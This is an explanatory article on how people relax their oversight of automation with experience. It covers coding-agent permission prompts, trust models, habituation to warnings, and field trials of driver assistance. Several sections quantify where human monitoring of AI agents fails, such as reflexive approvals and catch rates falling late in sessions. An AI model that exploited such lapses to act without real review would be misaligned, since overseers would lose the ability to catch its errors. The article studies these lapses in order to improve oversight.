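# How quickly people accept automation and relax their oversight once they get used to it

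## What acceptance and oversight mean, and how their change is measured

Most automated systems still need people to watch them. Pilots monitor autopilots, drivers watch the road while the car steers, and programmers read the code that AI tools write. People who work with such a system for weeks or years often come to check it less, and companies and regulators sometimes reduce the checking they require. This concern is older than modern AI. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge counted over-reliance and reduced vigilance among the "ironies of automation", as *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) notes. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

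The change can come much faster with coding agents, AI programs that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In the first week, a developer might read each command before approving it and look up anything unfamiliar. By the third month, she might approve requests almost without looking and have told the agent to stop asking about most commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee clicks through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6% figure is too low because it is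 self-reported.

### Acceptance, trust, reliance and oversight

It is tempting to say that the developer has come to trust her agent. Nothing in her conduct proves it.

Acceptance is a person's willingness to use an automated system or let others use it, shown in stated attitudes or conduct. Trust is narrower than acceptance. It is the expectation that the system will do the task well in a situation where failure would have bad consequences. Reliance means acting on what the system does or says, however much the person claims to trust it. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." In their account, beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but intentions become behaviour only as far as time, workload and effort allow. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

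Oversight is human activity that can detect and stop or correct a system's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and adds that the overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. By that standard, many approvals are not oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for approval to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

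The same work shows that people can rely on an agent without trusting it much. In 80 of the 290 problem reports it covers, users had let the agent act without asking permission. Such users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case among 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He said "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first ..." and the episode did not make him more cautious.

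People may rely on a system they distrust simply to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). They may also do so because they doubt themselves. A classic model, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) takes up, treats delegation as a comparison between trust in the automation and confidence in oneself. A person who rates the system at four out of ten and herself at three will tend to hand over the task.

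Partial automation is driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. A driver's ability to step in is separate from their trust in the automation and their willingness to delegate to it. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) observes that a person can delegate willingly but be unable to resume control, or distrust the automation and still be fully able to intervene.

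Checking less is sometimes justified. Calibration is how closely a person's trust or checking matches the system's actual reliability, and people can trust a system too little as well as too much. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual risk of failure warrants. The developer in her third month is complacent only if the agent is still dangerous enough to justify the reading she has given up, so judging whether she is complacent requires measuring the agent as well as her.

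### Attention, permissions and rules

The developer looked less at what the agent was doing and gave it standing permission to act. The company behind the agent could also change the default for everybody. These three changes happen at different speeds, and Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, offers an example of each.

Attention can fade within hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment, run by an outside vendor, in which paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Testers blocked the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Part of this decline is probably habituation, a weakening response to a signal repeated without consequence. Attention can recover after a night's sleep or a fright.

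Permissions change over weeks and remain in place until somebody revokes them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Rules tend to stay the same for a while and then change abruptly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the program's original default, which was to ask users before running commands or modifying files. On August 14, 2026, the company began opening new sessions on several plans in a mode where an automated classifier reviews each action instead, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. A new user who accepts that default never has a first week of carefully approving actions. Government rules usually change even more slowly. Article 14 of the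 European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, and only legislators can remove that duty.

Strict permission settings do not guarantee that people pay attention. Only 3 of the 16 participants in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read consent prompts carefully, and those who always chose "Allow Once" over "Always Allow" were not necessarily safer. Oversight can also change form. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, such as tracking a model's errors over many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. If a hospital's radiologists double-check fewer scans while a senior colleague audits more of them, the hospital has not necessarily reduced its oversight.

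Oversight relaxation means a lasting reduction in the checking that people do or that a product, organisation or law requires. A brief lapse, such as checking less on one tired afternoon, does not count. Drift is a broader term for gradual change in acceptance or oversight, in either direction, as people gain exposure to automation.

Exposure is the amount of experience a person has with a system, and researchers measure it in prompts, sessions, trips, weeks or years. Walker and colleagues object to counting only time or distance. In their view, a driver who has watched a car hold its lane through a hundred wide motorway curves has learned about one situation and may be a novice in every other.

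### Ways of following change

A panel study measures the same people at two or more times, so it can show who changed and by how much. It is expensive, and people drop out of it. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time. Most opinion polls work this way. They can track a whole country for decades, but they don't show whether any individual changed.

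In a field trial, researchers give people a system and observe them using it under real conditions. Walker and colleagues describe one in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off by the fifth. Because the trial measured the same people repeatedly, it was also a small panel study. Researchers cannot observe trust directly, however, and this trial measured it with a questionnaire. Walker and colleagues warn that trust measures often lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

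Usage logs record what people do, but not what they think. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records of code review to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Logs like these are large, cheap to collect, and don't rely on people's memory. Salerno and colleagues surveyed people once, asking them to recall how their carefulness had changed, which is weaker evidence of change than any of these designs provide.

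### How an average can mislead

Suppose 60 people use a system and each rates their trust in it at 7 out of 10. A year later, after good experiences with it, all 60 rate their trust at 7.5. By then, 40 sceptics have also started using it, perhaps because their employer insisted. They rated their trust at 4 before they started and still do. The average among users has therefore fallen from 7.0 to (60 × 7.5 + 40 × 4) / 100 = 6.1.

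Average trust fell by 0.9 points although nobody's trust fell. The drop has two parts:

change in average = (share of old users × their change) + (share of newcomers × gap between newcomers and the old average)

which comes to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (4 − 7) = 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9. A panel of the original users would show a gain of half a point. A survey of all 100 people in both years, users or not, would show a rise from 5.8 to 6.1. All three results are correct, and a headline about "falling trust among users" would still lead most readers to the wrong conclusion.

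A similar pattern appears in real logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months and gave no sign that the longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's explanation for the steady median is that inexperienced users, who give the agent less latitude, kept joining.

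When unhappy users leave, the average moves the other way. If 80 users rate a system 7 and 20 rate it 2, the average is 6. If those 20 quit, it rises to 7, though again nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person with their own past avoids this problem, but still covers only people who stayed long enough to study. Yu and colleagues analysed 400 of the 2,494 reviewers in their dataset, a group that excludes anyone who gave up on agent-written code after three bad experiences. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, so their finding that errors rarely changed people's habits provides little evidence about people who quit because of errors.

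People may intervene less because the system has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures alone don't show whether staff intervened less because the agent was better or because they were paying less attention. Yu and colleagues have the same problem, because the agents in their data received updates during the study and they had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, which is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general but doesn't rule out that the agents improved.

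The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays fixed. For most people in 2015, "Do you trust self-driving cars?" was about a prototype they had seen on the news, while today it may be about a taxi they took last week. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* makes the related point that when one assistant gives navigation advice, explains hazards and helps control the car, a general trust rating hides differences in trust between those tasks. Survey results are easier to compare over time when the questions name the system and the task, although the product may have changed while keeping the same name.

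### Approval rate and catch rate

The approval rate is the share of a system's requests or outputs that a human reviewer accepts. Logs record it automatically, so it is the usual measure of relaxed oversight. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer stops. Anthropic finds that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and interprets this as a sign that they click reflexively. That may be right, especially since users reject 39% of the agent's plans. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% were harmless.

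Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise, shows what is missing. As *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains, it separates sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before deciding. Sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(needless rejection rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. The best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out, and also on how common errors are. If p is the share of harmful requests, a reviewer who wants to minimise expected cost should reject once the evidence favours harm over harmlessness by a factor of

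β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed harm).

When harmful requests fall from 3% to 1% of the total, β roughly triples. A fully attentive reviewer should then approve more, and will also catch a somewhat smaller share of what is harmful. Invented figures show how this compares with a reviewer who has stopped reading:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Catch rate | Needless rejections | Approval rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
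|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3% | 80% | 10% | 88% | 2.1 |
| Later, still attentive | 1% | 60% | 3% | 96% | 2.1 |
| Later, barely reading | 1% | 20% | 3% | 97% | 1.0 |

The two later reviewers look almost the same in a log of approvals, but one stops three times as many harmful actions as the other. The catch rate shows this difference. Combined with the rate of needless rejections, it also shows whether a reviewer has lost sensitivity or only moved the criterion. Whether lost sensitivity is complacency still depends on how serious a missed harm would be.

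Researchers who lack a catch rate rely on indirect signs of effort, which give conflicting results. In Yu and colleagues' data, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, which suggests less inspection. But the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a steady shift in approval behaviour but no matching decline in the language of review comments.

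Researchers usually have to plant errors to measure a catch rate directly, because real errors are rare and missed ones often stay unknown. The experiment that Anthropic commissioned showed each of 1,053 testers one planted dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. Anthropic was making the case for its automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions compares different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts by then may have been hastier from the start. Following one person's catch rate over months would require planting errors repeatedly, and a reviewer who has spotted one may start looking for the next.

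## How each success or failure changes trust and checking

Experimenters can control when a machine fails and have people rate their trust in it after every use, which rarely happens outside the laboratory. Their work suggests several reasons why an individual comes to check less. People learn from a system's record how far to trust it, they look at a steady system less often when other work competes for their attention, and they stop noticing a warning that keeps appearing without consequence. The first can be rational, and the other two can happen even when the person's opinion of the system has not changed.

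### Learning to trust a machine

In 1994 Bonnie Muir drew on research on trust between people to propose that a person first trusts a machine because its actions are predictable, later because the machine as a whole seems dependable, and eventually out of faith that it will cope with new situations. Muir and Neville Moray tested this on operators of a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. According to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), they found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

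Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students and again with engineering students, and asked drivers of a simulated car with partial automation similar questions. Dependability was generally the best predictor. The groups were small and the results come from comparing people's answers to different questions, so the order remains unsettled. But none of the experiments found that people begin by studying what the machine does and generalise later. A newcomer may well start from a general impression of the system, and if so, may not check it carefully in the first week.

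John Lee and Neville Moray put numbers on the process in 1992. Their participants also ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, with two pumps and a heater that they could control by hand or leave on automatic. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, there were 60 trials over three days, a pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. With its products multiplied out, it is

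T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust after trial t, and P is the performance of the plant and its operator together, as a percentage of the best possible. F codes the size of the fault, from 1 (a pump 15% off its setting) to 4 (35% off).

Suppose a fault of size 4 occurs once and does not reduce output. Trust immediately falls by 0.740 × 4, or about 3 points. If the pump works on the next trial, the remaining drop is 0.570 × 2.96 − 0.296 × 4, or about half a point. A fault that continues eventually lowers trust by about 4 points. Real faults usually reduce output too, which makes trust fall further and recover more slowly. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on three automatic controllers, also found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. In its second experiment, trust, self-confidence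 and individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers, so ratings of this kind are related to behavior.

The equation includes only very recent trials. Lee and Moray tried adding older ones, but the fit did not improve. Raeth and Reising suspected that experienced military pilots would remember more, so they replaced the last trial with a weighted average of many. In their simulation of a mission with seven failures, the simulated pilot who weighted old and recent trials more evenly lost less trust but took about 17 minutes longer to regain 90% of it. No real pilots took part, so this is only a prediction. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, add that nothing in the equation explains why trust should be a simple sum of these terms,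 and that it may not apply outside the experiment that produced it.

The equation also treats a fault on the thousandth trial exactly like a fault on the tenth. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid this with a Bayesian model, in which a person starts with some expectation and revises it with each new piece of evidence. The model keeps two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. A success adds an amount w_s to α and a failure adds w_f to β. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the good share of the total:

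trust = α / (α + β)

As α and β grow, each new success or failure changes trust less. Suppose a person starts with α = β = 1 and adds 1 to α for each success and 1 to β for each failure. After nine successes in ten trials, another failure lowers her trust from 83% to 77%. After 90 successes in 100 trials, it lowers her trust from 89% to 88%. If people learn like this, an accident will reduce new users' trust far more than experienced users' trust.

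Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Its predictions of reported trust had a root-mean-square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. Some people didn't fit the model at all, either because they reported almost no trust throughout or because their trust kept rising and falling. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also sorts people into three types by how their trust changes, so a single curve for all users will describe some of them badly.

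### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Researchers commonly say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Yang and colleagues measured how much trust rose and fell in 75 people who took a memory test with an automated helper. In each of 40 trials, participants picked the picture they thought they had seen before, saw the helper's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the helper from 0 to 100. Each wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and each correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

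An unbiased learner would behave in much the same way, even though the pattern looks like a bias against machines. In the Bayesian model with equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success whenever trust is above 50%, because a person who expects success learns little from it. The ratio of the two movements is trust / (1 − trust), so at 75% trust a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. Yang and colleagues found ratios of about 2.6 and 3.1 in the two comparisons where only the helper's correctness differed. Average trust at the end was between 57 and 82 points, depending on the helper's reliability, so the model can explain these ratios without a special aversion to failure.

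Better evidence for an aversion comes from the weights that Guo and Yang estimated for each person, since w_f was larger than w_s for most of them. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) builds the asymmetry in by switching between different linear equations. Extra weight on failures should make people too cautious in the long run. With a system of constant reliability r, trust in the Bayesian model settles at

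r w_s / (r w_s + (1 − r) w_f)

With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 20 for each success (w_s) and 50 for each failure (w_f), trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%.

One reason people might check too little is that, unlike the participants in these experiments, they often don't learn about every failure at work. Suppose the same person notices only one failure in five and counts the rest as successes. Her trust settles at 95%, above the system's true reliability. Someone who checks less will notice fewer failures, trust the system more and have even less reason to check.

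Failures that do no harm also reduce trust less. When the helper was wrong, participants' trust fell by 5.0 points if they abandoned a correct answer to follow it, and by 3.7 points if they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this disconcerting, because the helper was equally wrong both times. A reviewer who catches a system's error may therefore learn less from it than one who lets it through.

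Trust can also stay low after a system has improved. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials, with automated recommendations whose reliability changed. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and then declined. But trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment the system started at 70%, and trust rose. The Bayesian model can produce a similar result. If reliability rises evenly from 50% to 100%, a quarter of all recommendations will have been wrong by the last trial. With weights of 20 and 50, trust is then about 55%, even though the system has stopped making mistakes. The order of successes and failures therefore matters, and people who first use a poor early version of a product may keep checking it more than they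 need to long after it improves.

A break in use seems to undo part of what people have learned. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues had 25 people supervise a simulated car with partial automation in two sessions a week apart. Trust rose during the first session for 17 people, 12 of whom came back with less trust than they had left with. It fell for seven, six of whom came back with more. The line of best fit implies that a little over half of each change disappeared during the week. Some of this reversal is probably an artefact, because the change during the first session and the change over the week are both calculated from the same rating at the end of that session. Anyone who happened to answer a little too high on that rating would appear to gain trust and then lose it.

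Experience still affects trust after longer breaks. Hunter and colleagues cite an experiment with flawless automated cars in which trust had not changed significantly after eight weeks. In driving-simulator experiments on takeover warnings, trust rose during use and dropped over the following four months, but was still higher than before the first drive. Someone returning to a system after a long break will probably be a bit more careful than when she left, but less careful than a beginner.

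### Complacency when there is other work to do

A person can rate a system accurately and still fail to check it. The standard demonstration is an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Twenty-four people worked at a simplified flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to notice the malfunctions that the automation missed and step in. For some participants, the automation always handled the same share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

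People using automation with constant reliability caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for people using automation whose reliability alternated. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When participants had no task except watching the gauges, they detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

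People apparently kept watching the alternating automation because its performance changed. Its level of reliability cannot explain this, since its average reliability fell between those of the two constant versions. People using the constant versions were still capable of monitoring, because people who had no other tasks monitored well. People seem to shift their attention to other tasks once a system has behaved consistently for a while, even if its performance has been consistently mediocre.

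A low detection rate alone does not prove complacency, because even an ideal operator with three tasks would look less often at the one that usually needs no intervention, and would occasionally miss a malfunction. But in this experiment, the participants with alternating automation had the same other tasks and caught more than twice as many malfunctions, so the workload left room for better monitoring. The participants were not professional pilots, and the experiment took a few hours, whereas field data on drivers cover weeks.

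The result casts doubt on the common hope that people will stay alert if a system fails often enough. The less reliable of the two constant systems missed nearly half of all malfunctions. The result also means that a person's catch rate can vary a great deal with what other work they have. A reviewer who does well when she has only an agent's requests to read may do much worse when she reads them between meetings.

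### Habituation to repeated warnings

People can become habituated without making any judgement about the system, much as they stop hearing a clock in the room. Most studies of security warnings tested people in a single session, so they cannot show whether habituation lasts.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation to warnings over longer periods in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In their first experiment, people looked at computer security warnings on five consecutive working days while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly between days. In the second, a three-week field trial, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded these warnings substantially less as the weeks went by. In both experiments, warnings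 held people's attention better if their appearance changed each time they were shown.

The overnight recovery fits the decline within single sessions among the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts. It also shows why changes within a session should be separated from changes across days. A reviewer may recover somewhat each night and still be less attentive on Friday morning than on Monday morning. Testing people only at the start of their sessions will underestimate the loss of attention, and testing them only at the end will overestimate it.

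Habituation differs from trust learning in what would reverse it. New evidence that a system is dangerous should lower a person's trust, but it has little effect if she no longer reads the prompt in which the danger appears. Changing the prompt's layout can bring back her attention, even if it adds no information about the system. Habituation also gives designers a reason to show fewer prompts, since each harmless one makes people a little more likely to ignore the next.

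### When checking less is rational

People need not keep checking as often as they did at first, because checks take time and a long record without failures is evidence that the automation is reliable. A simple model shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a user has no idea at first how often an agent makes a harmful error, and treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n actions without an error, the error rate she should expect for the next action is

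1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It matches the Bayesian trust model above with both starting totals and both weights set to 1. If an error would cost L, a check costs c, and a check catches an error with probability q, then checking the next action pays as long as

q × L / (n + 2) > c

If an error takes 600 minutes to repair and a check takes one minute, a user who catches half of all errors should check until she has seen 298 clean actions, while one who catches 5% should stop after 28. Anthropic's testers caught roughly 5% late in a session. Habituation can therefore appear to justify itself, because once prompts have dulled a person's attention, reading them is no longer worth a minute of her time. The rule doesn't settle whether she should give up checking or find a way to check better. If her inattentive glance takes only six seconds, the limit goes back to 298.

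These stopping points depend heavily on easily overlooked assumptions. The table shows the number of actions after which checking is no longer worthwhile, using the same costs as before.

| Assumption | Catches 50% of errors | Catches 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All error rates equally likely at first, every error comes to light | 298 | 28 |
| Same, but the record contains one error | 598 | 58 |
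| User expects about one error in 100 actions at the start | 200 | Never pays |
| Errors come to light only when a check catches them | 598 | 598 |

The second row shows that one failure should double the length of the record a careful person needs before she stops checking. In the third row, someone who begins with a good opinion of the system needs less evidence, so she stops checking sooner or never checks at all.

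The last row is the most troubling. The basic model assumes that an error the check missed will become obvious sooner or later. This is plausible for a crashed program, but a subtle security hole or a wrong figure in a report may stay hidden. A clean record may then only mean that the user has caught nothing. For a long record, the expected error rate becomes 1 / (q(n + 2)), and q cancels out of the comparison because a poor check prevents less harm but passing it is also weaker evidence that all is well. A user who catches 5% of errors and has seen none in 28 actions should still expect an error rate of about 38%, compared with 3% under the basic model. If she stops checking at that point, she is making a serious mistake and will probably not find out.

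Averages also don't show how high the error rate could still be after a clean record. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean actions in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n clean trials, so 300 clean actions are still compatible with an error rate near 1%. At that rate, a check that catches half of all errors saves three minutes for each minute it takes. A single user who cares only about her average loss can ignore this upper limit, but a company that sets one policy for a million users has more reason to plan for it, because all of them are exposed to the same mistake.

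Rare, very large losses are a bigger problem still, because the model assumes that all errors are the same size. Suppose an agent destroys something worth 10,000 minutes of work once in 2,000 actions. The expected loss is five minutes per action, so a one-minute check that catches half of these errors saves two and a half minutes on average and remains worthwhile indefinitely. Yet the chance of seeing no such error in the first 300 actions is 86%, so most users will have seen a spotless record by the time when, under the basic model, they would stop checking. Users also learn little about this risk from frequent small errors. If an agent often misnames a variable and quickly corrects it, they learn how it handles variable names, but little about whether it will delete a database.

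The model also assumes that the system stays the same. An update can make part of the record irrelevant, and few users will know which part.

### When the system's makers respond to less checking

We have assumed so far that the error rate does not depend on whether anybody checks. That is reasonable for a pump, but a company that makes an AI product can decide how much to spend on safety, and may decide differently depending on how closely customers check. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model this as a repeated game between users and developers, and define trust as reduced monitoring, which an observer can measure.

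Developers in the game can supply a safe system, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. Users can adopt the system always, never or conditionally. One type of conditional user checks every round and drops a developer whose system proves unsafe. Another type does the same until it has seen several safe rounds in a row, then checks only occasionally. In the main example, a relationship lasts ten rounds, and this second type starts to trust the developer after three safe rounds and then checks one round in four. Its monitoring costs are less than half those of a user who checks every round.

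In the example, the developer gains 4 per round from adoption, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5. If users check and leave after the first bad round, the unsafe developer's average drops to 0.39. Users who check can therefore keep a system safe even when the official penalty is too small to do so.

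Bashir and colleagues then let users and developers copy whatever strategies earn more. With that small penalty, all developers soon supply safe systems if checks are cheap. At a cost of 0.5 per check, behaviour cycles. When systems are safe, checking seems wasteful and users stop. Some developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to the user, most users stop checking, developers exploit them and adoption collapses. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, however, universal adoption of safe systems without checking is stable.

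An automated system may have a clean record because its users have been checking it. If so, the record is a poor guide to what will happen once they stop. Each user also has an incentive to leave the checking to others.

The model is not based on data from real users or companies, and two of its simplifications make monitoring look more effective than it is. First, a developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole relationship, so none can behave well for three rounds, win the user's trust and then cut corners. Second, a check always reveals an unsafe system. If checks caught only one unsafe action in twenty, a user would need about twenty checks to find one, so even when a single check takes little effort, monitoring may in practice take enough to produce the cycles or the collapse.

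## How drivers' attention changes in their first weeks with driver assistance

Researchers can study how people get used to automation in everyday driving by using cameras to record drivers' eyes and hands on every trip in cars with driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit American safety organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have run several such trials, each lasting about a month. In most of the groups they followed, drivers became less attentive within weeks. It is hard to tell how much of that change comes from the automation and how much from getting used to a new car.

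### What partial automation leaves to the driver

Partial automation, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Drivers must still watch the road for hazards that the system misses and take over at once if it fails. In the versions that IIHS and MIT studied, drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

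Both systems used a sensor in the steering wheel to measure turning force, and the car displayed a reminder if the sensor registered none for a while. Neither system checked where the driver was looking, so a driver could get a reminder while watching the road closely with her hands resting on the wheel. She could also read a text message and stop the reminder by nudging the wheel with her knee.

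### Ten Volvo drivers and a correction

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. IIHS, which announced the results in November 2020, said that after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

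Both numbers were too low. IIHS found errors in how analysts had coded the video, recoded all the Volvo footage and added a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The new figures are more than 3 times and 17 times. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) published the recoded data in *Rinse and repeat*, together with data from 19 more drivers. There, the 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in weeks 3 and 4, although the correction describes both figures as changes over the month. Compared with their own first two weeks, the drivers' odds of having both hands off the wheel rose by a factor of 9.6.

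An odds ratio compares the odds of a behaviour in two situations, where the odds are the time people spend doing it divided by the time they don't. For rare behaviour, the ratio is close to "times as likely". Driving with both hands off the wheel was rare. In weeks 3 and 4, all ten drivers together produced only about an hour of usable highway video with Pilot Assist on, and they had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of it, or just under four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the 17-fold figure runs from 3.4 to 88. Drivers very probably did take their hands off more, but four minutes of video is too little to determine how much more.

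The evidence on distraction is even weaker. Analysts looked for activities that occupy the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. With Pilot Assist on, these took up 5.7% of the time in the first two weeks and 18.8% in the last two. The odds ratio is 3.28, but its confidence interval (0.96 to 11.2) just includes 1, which would mean no change. The same drivers were distracted for 12.1% of their manual driving at first and 16.8% later. At first they were less distracted with the automation than without it, but by the end they were about as distracted either way.

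### Why one group was distracted from the start

A Volvo dealer installed two software updates on the research cars during the project, so Reagan and colleagues split their 29 drivers into three groups. The original ten drivers, group A, drove before either update. The ten in group B drove between the updates, and the nine in group C drove after both.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
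| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Odds ratio, later against earlier weeks, Pilot Assist | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Odds ratio, later against earlier weeks, manual driving | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |
| Hours of video with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
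| Hours of video with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Group B's attention also drifted, but in a different way from group A's. Its drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel, and they used electronics less as time went on. But they spent more time on traditional tasks such as eating and grooming, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of their time with Pilot Assist (odds ratio 23.7). The 24.0% figure again comes from little more than half an hour of driving.

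Drivers in Group C hardly changed. From the first two weeks, they were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when driving manually. The gap then narrowed slightly because they became more distracted in manual driving.

Cruise control without lane centring had smaller and less consistent effects. Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves and did similar tasks more often with it, but tended to use electronics less.

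The software is one possible reason for the difference between the groups. After the June 2017 update, the car kept steering in places where it had previously stopped steering, such as curves and exits without lane lines. The July 2018 update made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent, which should have made group C more careful. But the researchers also changed the training. Groups A and B heard about the system's limits, mostly from Volvo's scripts, while group C heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The researchers also switched from recruiting people who commuted five days a week to recruiting people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week. With 29 drivers, no analysis can separate the effects of these three changes.

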